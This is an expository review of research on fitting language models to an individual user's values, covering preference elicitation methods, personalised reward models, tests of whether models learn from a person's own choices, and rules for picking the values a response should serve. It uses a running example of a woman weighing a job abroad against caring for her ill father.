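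By this measure, her time is better spent on a questionnaire. The 57 ratings in Schwartz's questionnaire, each on a six-point scale, could provide up to 147 bits, although the true figure is much lower because three items measure each value and people often rate them alike. She also reads one sentence per item instead of two whole responses. But unlike choices between responses, the questionnaire can't show how she would like the system to talk to her about her father.

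### Skipping questions that earlier choices settle

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, point out that a system may be unsure about a pair of responses even though the person's earlier choices already imply which one she would prefer. Their method looks for such pairs and doesn't ask about them, to avoid wasting her answers.

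The method first requires easily obtained scores for each response on several dimensions. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic evaluator that rates correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and quality of reasoning. For each choice, subtracting the rejected response's scores from the chosen one's gives a direction. These directions, and all sums of them with positive weights, form a preference cone.

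With family and career as the dimensions again, the woman's first choice gave the direction (2, −1). If she then prefers the response about her whole situation to the list of visa requirements, her second choice gives (1, 2). If one response in a new pair scores three points higher on family and one point higher on career, the pair's direction is (3, 1), the sum of the first two. Any weights that agree with both of her choices must also favour this response, so there is no need to ask her about this pair. Her answer to a pair with the direction (−1, 2) would add something new, because neither that direction nor its opposite is a positive combination of the directions from her earlier choices.

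The method generates eight candidate responses and removes any that another candidate clearly beats by this reasoning. It then picks the two remaining responses whose relative scores vary most across the directions still compatible with her choices. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the share of questions about already beaten responses shrinks towards zero.

The proof assumes the cone is correct, but one careless choice can distort it. The method rejects a new choice only if it contradicts all the existing rules by a clear margin. A mistake that passes this check could lead the system to skip questions it should have asked, and real choices are noisy enough for this to matter.

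Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same number of questions and compared the resulting language models, but they don't report how many questions their method saves. On AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of test requests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the cone won 60.7% of comparisons. The best competing method reached 59.4%, and ordinary training without selecting pairs reached 59.0%. Removing only the filter lowered the result to 58.9%, so the filter seems to help.

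AI models supplied all the preferences in these experiments. Three different AI models stood in for users in the personalisation test, and the cone beat the best competitor by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The method also worked better when it started with a moderate number of existing choices, which a new user doesn't have. It is a sound idea for long-term use by one person, but nobody has yet shown that it would shorten a first session of ten questions.

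### Asking when the request arrives

A system can also wait until the user asks for something and then find out what she wants from the response. Pădurean and colleagues' method, UserAlign, generates a pool of candidate responses and asks her to compare them in pairs. Each pair contains the response that looks best so far and the candidate that could beat it by the most under any weights still possible. UserAlign assumes that her choices contain no errors, so after each one it discards every set of weights that is inconsistent with it. It stops when no remaining candidate could be much better than the best response so far.

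In the experiment with 960 people, participants also judged a response picked at random from the same pool, a control that the test of PReF lacked. The figures below show the share of comparisons won against the language model's ordinary answer among people who followed their own tastes on questions such as what to cook for dinner.

| How the system picked the response | After 5 choices | After 10 choices |
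|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 44% | 44% |
| From choices between random pairs | 73% | 77% |
| From choices between pairs that UserAlign selected | 79% | 86% |

Responses from the pool were slightly worse on average than the ordinary answer, so the gains must come from the participants' choices. Most of the gain came from asking any questions, and selecting them well added another nine points after ten choices. Selection helped less with images, where the result after 20 choices was 82% with selection and 79% without it.

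These results are better than PReF's, but the task was easier. UserAlign learned about a single request and then answered that same request, whereas PReF had to apply what it learned to new ones. UserAlign also doesn't retain what it learns, so the woman would have to make another set of choices when she asked how to divide the cost of a carer. Ten comparisons could show her most of a pool of 20 responses, and by then she could pick one herself. Reading that many is not much work when she is choosing dinner, but few people would want to read a dozen versions of advice about leaving a dying parent.

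Treating answers as error-free is also riskier here than with food. Pădurean and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short task. Someone torn about a job abroad may not, and her first hesitant choice could rule out the advice she would have valued most.

### How well a sample predicts the rest

The evidence so far mostly concerns choices between responses. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested ten language models with direct statements about values, and the models did little better than GPT-4o. Given 200 of a person's survey statements, they predicted 56% to 65% of the person's other answers on the coarser questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Accuracy was about 80% for happiness and well-being but under 60% for economic values, where most questions had two options.

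Those figures are now out of date, but a second experiment in the same study still helps show how much data a system needs. Going from 50 statements to 200 had barely helped GPT-4o. Training a small Llama model on answers from up to 1,600 other people per question raised its accuracy from 54% to 75%, with the same 200 statements about each person being tested. Copying the majority answer among the most similar people in a group of 1,600 reached only 70%, so the trained model had learned more than a simple matching rule could extract. Other people's data helped far more than extra statements from the person, as the counting argument would suggest.

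In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) try to use such shared patterns to understand new users from only a few choices. They turn each choice into an estimate of the user's tastes with a margin of uncertainty, then combine the estimates, giving the more certain ones more influence. The user's weights depend on how close the combined estimate is to each of several typical patterns learned from the whole population. If the user has made only two choices, or conflicting ones, the estimate stays vague.

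On simulated users with very different tastes, this method predicted 95% of new users' choices, while a single reward model shared by everyone predicted 91%. PReF predicted only 81% for new users, compared with 94% for the users in its training data. Lee and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the gap suggests that good base functions don't guarantee good weights for a new user.

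The advantage nearly disappears with real people. Lee and colleagues' method correctly predicted 62% of the choices that new users in PRISM actually made, and the shared model predicted 60%. The results with simulated users probably overstate the advantage because, as Thonet and colleagues note, those users' preferences were weighted combinations of existing reward models. A weighted sum is exactly the right form for such preferences, but it may not be for a real person's.

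Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead search for starting weights from which one small adjustment, based on a few of a user's choices, best predicts that user's other choices. Their training also puts more emphasis on the users whose choices the model predicts worst. PRISM has about six conversations per person, and the method used half of them as evidence. On new users in PRISM, it reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for the shared baseline built on the same underlying model. On a collection of judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, each new user supplied 50 choices, and accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.0%. Fifty choices would take the woman around 20 minutes and, on this evidence, would lead to about one more correct prediction in every hundred.

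## Checking that the fitted model describes this person and not people in general

The usual measure of a fitted model is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on a person's choices that were not used in the fitting. Gains as small as one percentage point leave it unclear whether the model has learned anything about the individual. Suppose the woman with the job offer likes clear responses, as nearly everyone does, and that clarity alone decides 30% of her choices between two responses. A model based only on the general preference for clarity would predict those correctly and get half of the rest right by chance, scoring 65% for her and just as well for her brother. Personalised models score close to 65% on PRISM.

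A developer can find out what a model has learned about a person by changing something that should affect its predictions only if they depend on information about that person, and checking whether the predictions change.

### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition for this purpose. Like PReF and LoRe, it combines base reward functions using weights for each user, but it splits those weights into two terms:

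w_u = w̄ + δ_u

In the fitted reward, the term w̄ is the same for all users and defines the population direction, while δ_u is the difference between user *u* and w̄. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves an ordinary shared reward model, so any loss of accuracy is a measure of how much the personal terms contributed.

In the earlier example, the woman had weights of 0.8 on family and 0.2 on career, and her colleague had the reverse. If they were the only users, the shared weights would be about 0.5 and 0.5, and the personal terms would be (0.3, −0.3) for her and (−0.3, 0.3) for the colleague. Response A scored two points higher than B on family and one point lower on career. The shared weights put A ahead by 0.5, so without the personal terms the model predicts A for both people. That is right for her but wrong for the colleague, who leans towards B.

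Accuracy therefore reflects a personal term only if the term changes which response the model favours. Deleting the woman's term lowers her predicted chance of choosing A from 80% to 62%, but accuracy stays the same because the model still favours A. If she chose A, the Bradley-Terry penalty would rise from 0.22 to 0.47.

Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a collection of preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. They used 200 people from Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 usable choices in English, and half had made 225 or more. Deleting the personal terms changed accuracy for this group by 0.07 percentage points, with a margin of 0.19. On both collections, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to another user picked at random.

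On Community Alignment, the fitted model beat the pretrained reward model it started from by three points, but all of that gain came from the population direction. Directions fitted to two separate halves of the users predicted 67.0% and 67.2% of the same set of choices. Word count predicted only 50.8%, so a general preference for long responses doesn't explain this result.

The fitting procedure penalises large personal terms, which might explain the missing personal effect, but removing the penalty made no difference. Neither did looking only at the 37 users with at least 250 choices each. The researchers then held fixed everything they had learned from 140 users and fitted personal terms for the other 60.

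| Choices supplied by each new user | Population direction only | With a fitted personal term | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

On this evidence, a system that asked the woman to make ten choices and fitted her weights to them would have performed slightly better without using her answers.

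### Whether the method could have missed real differences

A null result like this could mean that the personal preferences are absent, or that the method can't find them. Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on 60 invented users with known tastes. All the users judged the same pool of responses, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising which user a response was written for. A single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices and each user's own direction predicted 91%, so the method can find personal preferences when they exist.

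They also added an artificial preference to the real PRISM data. They first removed any existing preference along one direction, then added one that was positive for one group of users and negative for another. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with about 15 choices per user. PRISM therefore has enough data to reveal some kinds of personal preference.

But the planted preference was easy to find. Every user had one of two opposite preferences, and even the weaker of the two strengths tested was half the size of a typical difference between two responses. If the woman's devotion to her father changes only one choice in twenty, this control doesn't show that the method would detect it. Even with the invented users, the method matched only about half of them to their own direction rather than another user's.

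Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist in the real data. The method processes each response with a single frozen reward model, which may have discarded the distinctions on which people differ. It also gives each user one fixed set of weights, so it would be a poor fit for someone who puts family first only while her father is ill. The result is strong evidence against fitting a few weights to choices like those in PRISM, but much weaker evidence that people lack stable values.

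### Positive results on PRISM

Several papers report that personalisation improves prediction on PRISM. Each paper split or selected the data in its own way, so only figures from the same paper can be compared fairly.

| Method | Personalised | Shared reward model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe, as published | 71.0% | 62.5% |
| LoRe, as rerun by Cai and colleagues | 63.0% | 64.4% |
| Cai and colleagues' own method | 64.9% | 64.4% |
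| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging many scorings | 68.1% | 63.3% |

The largest gain, reported for LoRe, is the least reliable. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe reached 71% accuracy even for new users who had supplied about four examples each. Eldagla and colleagues examined the released code and found that it stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected responses as lists. Rejected responses therefore reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and the model could identify the chosen response by punctuation. Correcting this lowered accuracy in their run from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model.

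Eldagla and colleagues say LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the error had affected the published figures. It isn't clear why the LoRe paper reported 71% when the faulty code produced 98%. Cai and colleagues also found LoRe slightly worse than a shared model, so there is little reason to rely on the original result.

Cai and colleagues report a gain of half a point. Accuracy on new users rose as those users supplied more examples, which suggests that the method adapts to them. However, the paper's ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) remove parts of the training method, not the adjustment for each user, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from adapting to the individual.

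*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case. Its model uses a person's past choices to write a description of the person and a scoring scheme for the current request, then scores the responses. It beat a shared reward model by two points on a version of PRISM that other researchers filtered to keep users who seemed suited to personalisation. Averaging 16 scorings for the user and 8 based on similar users raised the lead to almost five points. Some of the lead may come from reasoning before scoring, which the shared model doesn't do.

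One of the paper's comparisons comes close to the test with another user's direction. When P-GenRM relied only on the histories of eight similar users, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.7%, so the model clearly depends on the person's own history. In a separate trial on a sample of PRISM, OpenAI's o3 model correctly predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the user, and 66.2% with the user's written instructions, their ratings of which qualities mattered to them, and a description inferred from their history. Most of that information came from asking people what they wanted, which gives some support for asking the woman what she wants.

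Predicting a person's preferences more accurately doesn't guarantee better responses. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy produced responses of almost identical quality.

A conversation history also contains information other than preferences. The woman's past conversations show that she often asks about her father, and a model could use that fact without learning which responses she liked.

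### Reversing the labels

Suppose a prompt contains four of the woman's past choices, with each response marked as chosen or rejected. Each time, she chose the response that put her father first over the one that put her career first, and the model predicts that she will do so again. If we swap the marks, so that she appears to have chosen the career response each time, a model that learned from her choices should change its prediction, but one that relies only on how often her father comes up will not.

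In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on small reward models trained to read such examples. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check that each swap implied the opposite answer. They kept a swap only if at least one user fitted the new labels and every such user preferred the other response. After the swaps, the models still gave the same answer in 86% of the cases they had initially predicted correctly. An earlier paper, *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, likewise found that off-the-shelf language models had difficulty inferring preferences from past feedback in the prompt.

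The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. But accuracy on new requests was only 53%, so the models had mostly memorised the training data. This makes the 86% less surprising, because there is no reason to expect a prediction that is right by luck to change when the labels do.

The test is more informative when accuracy is high enough that it might suggest some personalisation. On a second dataset, one model reached 60% accuracy, but only 21% of its correct predictions changed after a swap. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. It raised the share of changed predictions from 7% to 9% on the first dataset but lowered it from 21% to 8% on the second.

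Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called preference-aligned test-time training, which writes the person's choices into temporary weights inside the model. For each past choice, the model processes the chosen and rejected responses separately. At the end of each one, it records the internal activations in certain layers, which are lists of numbers that summarise what it has read. Call these *k*⁺ for the chosen response and *k*⁻ for the rejected one. The method then updates a weight matrix *W* in each of those layers:

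W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vector *v* is a direction derived from the model's reward calculation, and η is the step size. When the model processes a new response with activations *k*, the update adds η*v* multiplied by the dot product of (*k*⁺ − *k*⁻) and *k*. In the simplest case, this raises the reward for responses similar to those the woman chose and lowers it for responses similar to those she rejected. The update takes one pass through the model, and the prompt no longer has to include her examples.

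Swapping the labels exchanges *k*⁺ and *k*⁻, which exactly reverses the adjustment, as Wang and colleagues prove for a single layer. The prediction changes only if the adjustment is larger than the model's shared preference. Suppose the shared preference puts the father-first response ahead by 0.5. If the woman's choices add 0.8, reversing them gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the model predicts the other response. If they add only 0.3, reversing them leaves a lead of 0.2, and the prediction stays the same.

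In the experiments, 78% of correct predictions changed after a swap, compared with 14% when the examples were in the prompt. Since the formula forces the adjustment to follow the labels, this result mostly confirms that the method works as designed. The accuracy figures below, for a model with half a billion parameters, are better evidence that the method is useful.

| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user | 120 simulated users |
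|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Four past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Temporary weights | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The two types of user in the first column differed only in whether they preferred helpful or honest responses. Wang and colleagues did not test the method on real people, who are inconsistent and differ in many more ways. The largest model they tested had about a billion parameters, so the 86% figure may not apply to current large models, which may be much better at reading labels.

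### Separating values from surface features

A model can follow the labels and still learn the wrong thing from them. Suppose every response the woman chose put her father first and was warm in tone, while every response she rejected put her career first and was brisk. Her values and her taste in tone would explain these choices equally well. Reversing the labels would reverse both explanations, so that test can't show which one the model learned.

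Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested which explanation language models prefer. They first showed a model examples in which a value and a surface feature always occurred together, then offered a choice that separated them. For the woman, the design would look like this:

| | Option that follows her value | Option that follows the surface feature |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Father first, warm (chosen) | None, because the two always agree |
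| Test | Father first, brisk | Career first, warm |

The benchmark's own scenarios concern choices between AI agents in areas such as law, health care and finance. It covers five values from Schwartz's theory and six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and keeping faith with others. The surface features include formal or informal address. The score is the share of test questions on which the model predicts the option that follows the value, so random guessing would score 50%.

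| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reasoning step by step | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

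The overall score was 30%, and every model did worse than guessing. Showing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which makes sense because more examples of the same kind can't separate the two explanations. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores, apparently because the models often focused on the surface features in their written reasoning. Results also varied by value, with models following tradition 51% of the time, well above their average.

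These scores are hard to judge without knowing how people would do. When Ashkinaze and colleagues checked the materials with people, participants who were told a user's values predicted the matching option 91% of the time. But they didn't have to infer the values from the examples, as the models did. Someone who has seen the woman choose only warm responses could reasonably guess that she likes warmth. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that real preferences are rarely so perfectly confounded. But the instruction to follow the value removes most of this ambiguity, and the models still scored only 33% on average.

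These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score differently. A more lasting finding is that the models matched options to values accurately when told which values were involved, but struggled to infer the values from the choices. This favours asking the woman to confirm a written statement such as "I want to be there for my father" over having the system infer it from the responses she picked.

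### A procedure for developers

A developer with a set of users' choices could check a fitted model as follows.

1. **Check the data.** Print several chosen and rejected responses exactly as the model receives them, and look for differences in formatting. Keep whole conversations out of the fitting, not single pairs, so that the model can't recognise text it has already seen. Treat accuracy near 98% as a warning, since people don't agree even with themselves that often.

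2. **Compare each user's model with a stranger's.** Predict the held-out choices with the shared model, with the user's own model and with the model of another user picked at random. Report the Bradley-Terry penalty as well as accuracy. Pool the results across users, because 15 choices from one person can't settle the matter: at 65% accuracy, the standard error is about 12 points. If two models disagree on one choice in ten, detecting a two-point difference takes roughly 1,000 choices. This step can therefore show that the method works for users in general, but not that the woman's own model is right.

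3. **Plant a preference.** Give some users an artificial taste, refit the model and see whether it finds the taste. Repeat with weaker tastes until it fails. A null result in step 2 says nothing about preferences weaker than that.

4. **Reverse the labels.** Swap chosen and rejected in a user's examples and count how many predictions change. Use pairs on which users disagree. If nearly everyone prefers the accurate response to the inaccurate one, a model that resists the swap may be right to do so.

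5. **Separate values from style.** Write new pairs in which the response that fits the user's stated value has the style she usually rejects, and ask her to choose. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses a related design, in which one response follows a user's personal criteria and the other violates them. Run the shared model on such pairs first. If it already predicts most of the choices, the pairs are measuring general quality.

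If the user's own model does no better than a stranger's model in step 2, the system should use the shared model for prediction and ask the user to state her values directly.

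## Working out what the values imply for a particular request

Even with an accurate profile of the woman's values, a system has to work out which of them the question involves, how each option would affect those values, and how to weigh them against each other.

### Why accurate values don't settle the advice

Most requests involve only some of a person's values. Schwartz (2022) writes that values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the person. The woman may care a great deal about protecting nature, but this has little bearing on how she and her brother should split the cost of a carer.

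Relevant values often conflict. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 requests for personal advice among the 10,000 they examined, and 23 of the 92 (25%) involved a conflict. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 35%. They counted a conflict when at least two central values came from different groups on Schwartz's circle, which leaves out conflicts within a single value. For example, if the woman had a young daughter who would thrive abroad, caring would be a reason both to go and to stay, so no score for caring could show which to choose.

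The same values can also imply different actions when the facts differ. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, give the example of a civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty. He would refuse to issue a friend's permit without following the procedure. But if the friend and a stranger were both drowning and he could save only one, he would save his friend rather than toss a coin.

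*Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) offers some evidence that a fixed list of values leaves out facts like these. The researchers studied the eight most active commenters in a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They had GPT-4o predict each commenter's verdict on a new story from five past comments, which they chose in several ways. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and, unlike plain accuracy, don't reward a model for always guessing the more common verdict.

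| How the system chose the five past comments | F1 score |
|---|---|
| At random, from other people | 72.2 |
| At random, from the same person | 75.0 |
| Same person, stories involving similar Schwartz values | 75.8 |
| Same person, stories with similar text | 76.8 |
| Same person, similar text, including different verdicts | 77.4 |
| Same person, stories with similar trade-offs between values | 78.1 |

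Matching stories by Schwartz's values did little better than picking the person's comments at random. Matching by trade-offs worked best, perhaps because a language model described the trade-offs in its own words and could keep more detail, such as "partner's emotional needs". Including different verdicts can reveal exceptions. Lee and Goldwasser give the example of someone who thinks parents should pay for a daughter's wedding unless she has already cancelled one. The differences between the methods are small, though, and the eight people were judging strangers' behaviour, not making their own decisions.

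People can also agree on the facts and share a value but disagree about whether an action serves that value. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an electric car. Someone who values nature will want one if they believe it is cleaner than the alternatives, and will dislike it if they believe it does more harm. Similarly, concern for security leads some people to oppose immigration, but someone who values security just as much may support immigration if they see no threat in it.

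Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested this idea with 1,724 people. Participants read short descriptions that presented possible actions neutrally, as serving a value or as working against it. They then reported what they believed the action did for the value, how they felt about it and whether they intended to do it. Their beliefs determined whether holding the value went with favouring the action or opposing it. The study measured intentions, not behaviour, but it shows why knowing that the woman values caring isn't enough. Caring is a reason to stay if she believes her father would decline without her, but a reason to go if she believes her new salary would buy him much better care.

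Such beliefs vary between groups as well as individuals. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* cites a finding that people in Turkey value equality as much as people elsewhere do but value gender equality less.

Finally, one action can serve opposite values. The woman might take the job to pay for her father's care, while her colleague might take the same job for the money and status. Caring and power are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, yet both people would want the same recommendation. A system therefore can't check whether it has followed someone's values by looking only at the option it recommended.

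### Choosing two target values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a simple rule to decide which values should guide a response. A language model first gives each of the 19 values a relevance score for the request. The score is 1 if the value is central or clearly implied, 0.5 if the request touches on it, and 0 if it has no bearing. The rule multiplies this score, *r*, by the person's centred score for the value, *u*:

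s_v = u_v × r_v

The two values with the highest products become the target values. If every relevance score is 0, as it should be for a question about visa fees, the system doesn't adapt the response.

Suppose this time that the woman's centred scores are 0.7 for self-direction, 0.9 for caring, 0.4 for achievement and −0.2 for security. She writes mostly about the job and mentions her father only briefly, so caring gets a relevance score of 0.5 and the other three get 1. The last two columns show the effect of changing the relevance score for caring.

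| Value | Her score | Relevance | Product | Product if caring has relevance 1 | Product if caring has relevance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Caring | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Achievement | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Security | −0.2 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| **Targets** | | | Self-direction, caring | Caring, self-direction | Self-direction, achievement |

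Raising the relevance of caring to 1 moves it from second place to first, but the two targets stay the same. The prompt barely changes, because it lists both targets as things she "STRONGLY values". Lowering the relevance to 0 replaces caring with achievement, so both targets now favour the job. This could happen if she didn't mention her father in her question, or if the language model overlooked him.

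The original result is also fragile, because caring beat achievement by only 0.05. If she had answered one of the three items on caring a point lower, her centred score for caring would have been about 0.58 and its product 0.29, so achievement would have taken its place.

The prompt also discards the size of each score. Under the labels Poole and Jahanbakhsh use for a whole profile, her 0.7 for self-direction would be a moderate priority and her 0.4 for achievement would be near average. But once either value becomes a target, the prompt describes it as one she strongly values. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores as lower priorities. Security would be listed, although her score of −0.2 is near average too.

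Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose two targets partly because one of their methods adds a vector to the model's internal states for each target, and using more than two tended to weaken each vector's effect and make the text less coherent. They also found two values enough for their test scenarios, but they had built each scenario around a conflict between two values. The woman's question involves at least three values that she rates above her average, so the rule has to drop at least one. Even so, responses written with two targets matched people's profiles better than those written with the whole profile in the prompt.

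The rule doesn't determine which option to recommend. A relevance score shows that caring is involved, but not whether going or staying would serve it better. The rule has no equivalent of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' alignment functions, so the language model has to determine this. It also has to choose between the targets when they conflict, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompt requires a clear recommendation.

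### How one new fact changes the advice

Suppose the woman's father lives alone and nobody else can look after him. Her targets are self-direction, which favours going, and caring, which favours staying. The system might sensibly advise her to turn the job down for now and ask whether the employer could hold it for six months.

Then her brother offers to move in with their father. Her values have not changed, and the relevance scores may not change, since the question still involves both her independence and her father's care. If the scores stay the same, the rule would return the same two targets. But her leaving would now harm her father much less, so a sensible response might be to advise her to accept the job and plan regular visits.

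How much the offer should change the advice depends on what she means by care. She wants to be there herself, so the better advice might be to accept only if the employer lets her come home at short notice.

Getting the facts right therefore matters as much as choosing the targets. An example from Poole and Jahanbakhsh shows how a system can fail at this. A person has been offered a funded six-month residency but helps older neighbours get their medication and feeds a sister's newborn twins in the evenings. The person's profile ranks achievement and self-direction highly, so these become the targets. The unpersonalised model recommended staying, while every version that used the profile recommended going.

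One of those responses justified its advice by saying that arrangements seemed to be in place for the people left behind. According to the request, others could step in, but it would be a scramble and would cause some small but real harms. The response thus made the conflict look easier to resolve than it was, in the direction the targets favoured. This is a single example from an 8-billion-parameter model, so it can't show how often the problem occurs.

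### When the relevant values are ones the person ranks low

The rule is flawed because it ranks irrelevant values, whose product is always 0, above relevant values with negative scores. Suppose the woman asks whether to buy extra travel insurance, and the only relevant values are security, at −0.2, and following rules, at −0.5. The other 17 values all tie at 0, so the two targets would come from those 17, and the advice she gets might emphasise tradition and hedonism.

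The paper's formula does not exclude irrelevant values, but an appendix describes the prompt as choosing among "scenario-relevant values", which suggests that the system excludes irrelevant ones in practice.

Excluding them would leave only security and following rules as targets. The prompt would then describe her as strongly valuing both, and the response would promote them, even though they are the two values she ranks below her average.

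Multiplication also reverses the effect of relevance when scores are negative. A value with a score of −0.5 and a relevance of 0.5 has a product of −0.25, so it ranks above a fully relevant value with a score of −0.3, even though the first value matters less both to her and to the request.

These cases may be fairly common. If half of a person's scores are negative and a request involves two randomly chosen values, both will have positive scores only about a quarter of the time. With four relevant values, at least two will have positive scores about 69% of the time. The true figures could be higher, because real requests don't involve values at random. For example, many people rank caring highly and also ask about family. The problem is probably somewhat less visible in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's scenarios, because each can have many relevant values.

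A simple fix would be to keep only values with a positive product, even if that leaves one target or none. The insurance question would then have no targets. The system should be careful about treating security as a low priority, because her ranking matters only if the request forces her to give up one value for another. If she can easily afford the insurance, nothing conflicts with security and the system can give its ordinary response.

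### Whether relevance differs between people

Poole and Jahanbakhsh use the same relevance scores for everyone, but they acknowledge that a situation may raise different values for different people. The best evidence comes from Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' *Whose Values?* (2025). They trained 1,079 Americans in Schwartz's values and had each person rate how strongly 30 social media posts expressed them. For example, everyone agreed that a post about invisible disabilities expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it also expressed humility.

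The correlation between two people's rankings of the values in a post averaged only 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This understates their agreement, because most posts express few values, so people give many scores of zero and one small difference can change the ranking considerably. Still, people disagreed substantially about some values. Their ratings for caring differed from the average of the other raters by about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.1 points across all values. This disagreement matters because the woman's advice depends heavily on how relevant caring is.

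For eight of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were also more likely to see it in a post. These included achievement, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. Caring was not one of them. The woman's colleague might therefore see her question as mainly about achievement, even if she doesn't.

Epstein and colleagues also tried to predict each person's ratings. The figures below are average correlations with the individual's own ratings.

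| Source of the ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0.17 |
| Another person | 0.20 |
| Average of the other people who rated the post | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.29 |
| The trained model, adjusted using 25 ratings by the person | 0.33 |

Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general see in a post, and the personal adjustment added a little more. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's relevance model works from a prompt alone. They cite other studies in which prompted models matched the consensus better than individual people did, but the scores may still be wrong for this woman.

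Judging whether a post expresses a value is also a different task from judging whether a decision involves it, so the disagreement may be larger or smaller for decisions. If the colleague sees achievement everywhere because he values it, multiplying his personal relevance score by his value score would partly count his ambition twice. Showing the woman the two targets and letting her replace one would be simpler than training a relevance model for her.

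### Weights and limits

In a weighted sum, any value can be traded off against the others, but some people treat certain values as limits. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of the belief that parents must never sexually abuse their children, which nobody would expect a parent to weigh against other goals. It also questions whether separate criteria can simply be added up.

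Giving the value a very large weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the woman would never move abroad while her father is dying, but would happily miss an evening with him each week to take a class. The table compares her options with staying at home and changing nothing, which scores 0. The first total uses weights of 0.7 for self-direction and 0.9 for caring, and the second raises the weight on caring to 2.5.

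| Option | Self-direction | Caring | Total, caring weight 0.9 | Total, caring weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job abroad | 5 | −3 | 0.8 | −4.0 |
| Job abroad with much more freedom | 10 | −3 | 4.3 | −0.5 |
| Evening class | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.1 |

With the lower weight, the system recommends both jobs. The higher weight rules out the jobs but also rules out the class, which she wants to take. Even then, a job with a self-direction score of 11 would beat staying at home. A limit represents her view better. The system could first reject any option that scores below −2 on caring, then use the ordinary weights to compare the rest. This excludes both jobs, whatever their other scores, and allows the class.

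The questionnaire can't show which values a person treats in this way. Someone who would never leave a dying parent and someone who would leave for a good enough job could both give the highest rating to every item on caring. Limits can also involve values that a person ranks low. The woman may care little about rules in general but refuse to lie on a visa form. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule could list following rules among her lower priorities, but she would want the opposite when filling in the form.

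A developer could ask her to write down her limits and check each option against them before choosing targets. But people sometimes state limits more firmly than they hold them, and two limits can together rule out every option. If she also promised never to live apart from her daughter, who has to move abroad, she would have to break one of the two limits.

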